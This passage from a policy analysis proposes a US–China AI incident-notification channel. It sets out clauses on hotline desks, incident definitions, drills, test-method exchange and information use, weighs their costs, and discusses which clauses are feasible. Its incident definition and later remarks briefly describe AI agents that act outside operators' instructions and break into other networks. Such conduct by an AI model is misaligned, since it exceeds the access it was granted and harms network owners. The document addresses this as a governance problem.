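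1. **Contact points.** Each government names a technical desk that is open at all hours, and a senior official, with a deputy, who can approve messages. The desks are CAISI and CNCERT. They stay open if either government suspends other talks.
2. **Incidents.** An AI incident is an event in which an AI system, acting outside its operator's instructions, gets past the access controls on a computer system in the other country. It is also an event in which a non-state group uses AI to attack critical infrastructure there or to work towards a weapon of mass destruction. Events with a common cause count as one incident. A government gives notice once it has confirmed the basic facts, if the operator or its computers are on its territory. The agreement does not cover systems run by armed forces or intelligence agencies.
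3. **Acknowledgement.** The receiving desk confirms every notice within one hour, with a reference number and the name of an engineer. This does not mean that its government accepts the sender's account.
4. **Drills.** The desks exchange a test message every day, and a person answers it. Twice a year they rehearse an invented incident with the officials who would approve real messages.
5. **Test methods.** Twice a year the two sides exchange methods they have already published for testing AI models, and engineers answer questions about them. They do not exchange unreleased models or private test questions.
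6. **Use of information.** Each side uses what it receives only to find, stop and repair incidents. It may inform victims and the companies that can help them. It does not give the information to intelligence agencies, publish it without the sender's consent or treat a notice as an admission of guilt.
7. **Review.** After a year the two governments compare their records and decide whether to renew, change or end the agreement.

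The draft does not cover stolen model weights. Washington would probably keep quiet about a theft at first, and including a promise that a government expects to break would weaken the other promises. The two governments could revisit the subject at the first review.

### What each clause would cost

| Clause | Gain | Cost to the United States | Cost to China | Likeliest objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
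| Contact points | Each side knows whom to call | About five CAISI staff | The CAC must let engineers reply without asking first | Beijing has ignored hotlines before |
| Incidents | Engineers know when to write | Most early notices would concern American agents | Officials must report embarrassing accidents | It leaves out military and spy agencies |
| Acknowledgement | A missing reply is obvious within an hour | Night staff who can read Chinese | Less freedom to use silence as a signal | A reply may look like acceptance of the sender's story |
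| Drills | Staff practise and find faults | Senior officials' time | The same, and some exposure of how decisions reach leaders | Each side learns how the other reacts |
| Test methods | Better tests in both countries | Some help to Chinese testers | Possible pressure to adopt American methods | It helps a rival |
| Use of information | Companies and engineers can be franker | It cannot cite Chinese notices in accusations | The same, and an exception to its rules on software flaws | Nobody can check it |
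| Review | A bad clause lasts only a year | A yearly argument in Washington | Washington gets an easy moment to leave | Either side can threaten not to renew |

History supports the objection to the first clause, but an unanswered American notice would leave the United States little worse off than sending none, and the daily test would show early on whether CNCERT was answering. Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's at Tsinghua, told The Straits Times that the two governments need only accept that they share some vulnerabilities to set up an alert system, and do not have to trust each other first.

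The military exception in the second clause is a loophole, since either government could hide an embarrassing accident by claiming that an intelligence agency ran the agent. Without the exception, though, neither defence establishment would let its government sign. Chinese officials might like the rest of the clause more than American companies do because, judging by the record of 2026, the United States would send most of the early notices. Washington could point out that China may send a larger share as its agents improve.

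Some in Congress will call the exchange of test methods a gift to China. Anyone can already read the published methods, so China would gain only American engineers' answers to questions about them. Those answers could still give away too much, so the two sides should agree on the subjects in advance and keep notes.

The sixth clause is the weakest, because neither side could tell whether its notices had reached the other's spies. Triolo told VOA that the channel's lifespan will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. The clause is still worth having because it would prohibit the most visible abuse, publishing the other side's notice as evidence of an attack.

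One year may bring few real warnings to review. Suppose that each country has a 20% chance of a notifiable incident in any quarter, the figure used earlier as an example for China. Two countries over four quarters give eight chances. The expected number of incidents is 8 × 0.2 = 1.6, and the probability of none at all is

0.8⁸ ≈ 17%

The reviewers could learn far more from the 365 daily tests. If CNCERT usually answered within ten minutes but missed several tests in the week after a new American chip rule, Washington would have some evidence of how reliable the channel would be in a worse dispute. Beijing could use the same records to check whether CAISI's desk stayed staffed through a government shutdown.

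### Which clauses are within reach

The two governments could sign the clauses on contact points, acknowledgement, drills, published test methods and review without new laws, but carrying them out would require money and permission. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, put CAISI's budget at $15 million a year, which is more than the Associated Press reported but still about a sixth of what its British counterpart gets. The CAC would have to tell CNCERT's engineers in writing that they may acknowledge a message without seeking approval. The Asia Society expects the wider process to take at least one to two years, so even these clauses may not be ready by the next meeting.

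The governments could also sign the definition now, but it would not work well until companies had to report incidents at home. Lee and Hedlin argue that requiring those reports is more urgent than the hotline itself. Two federal bills, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress, and the accord that American companies signed with the White House neither requires them to notify regulators nor sets deadlines. CAISI could partly fill the gap by adding a reporting promise to its voluntary agreements with five developers, though a company could still refuse.

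China could move faster because its regulators do not face the same political obstacles. Beijing said in May that it was speeding up work on a general AI law, The Free Press Journal reports. That law could require developers to report when their agents break into someone else's network, which China's current rules do not clearly require. Several agencies share oversight of AI, so the law would also have to specify which one notifies CNCERT.

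Limiting how the information is used would require legal changes in both countries. China would have to exempt the channel's messages from its rules on reporting software flaws. In the United States, a presidential promise not to treat a notice as an admission would not bind the states. State attorneys general have already opened investigations into OpenAI over Hugging Face, according to the Center for American Progress. Congress could bar the notice from being used in court while leaving the company liable for the break-in. Bessent, who has rejected AI companies' requests for protection from liability, would resist anything broader.

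The draft promises that neither government will hide incidents or pass the other's messages to its intelligence agencies, but there is not yet a way to verify either promise. Both can go into the text, but neither government should rely on them. The agreement should not limit training or require the governments to share results from unreleased models until inspectors have tools that work. A promise to test models before release might be added sooner, perhaps at the first review, if CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory have by then obtained matching scores on a harmless test.
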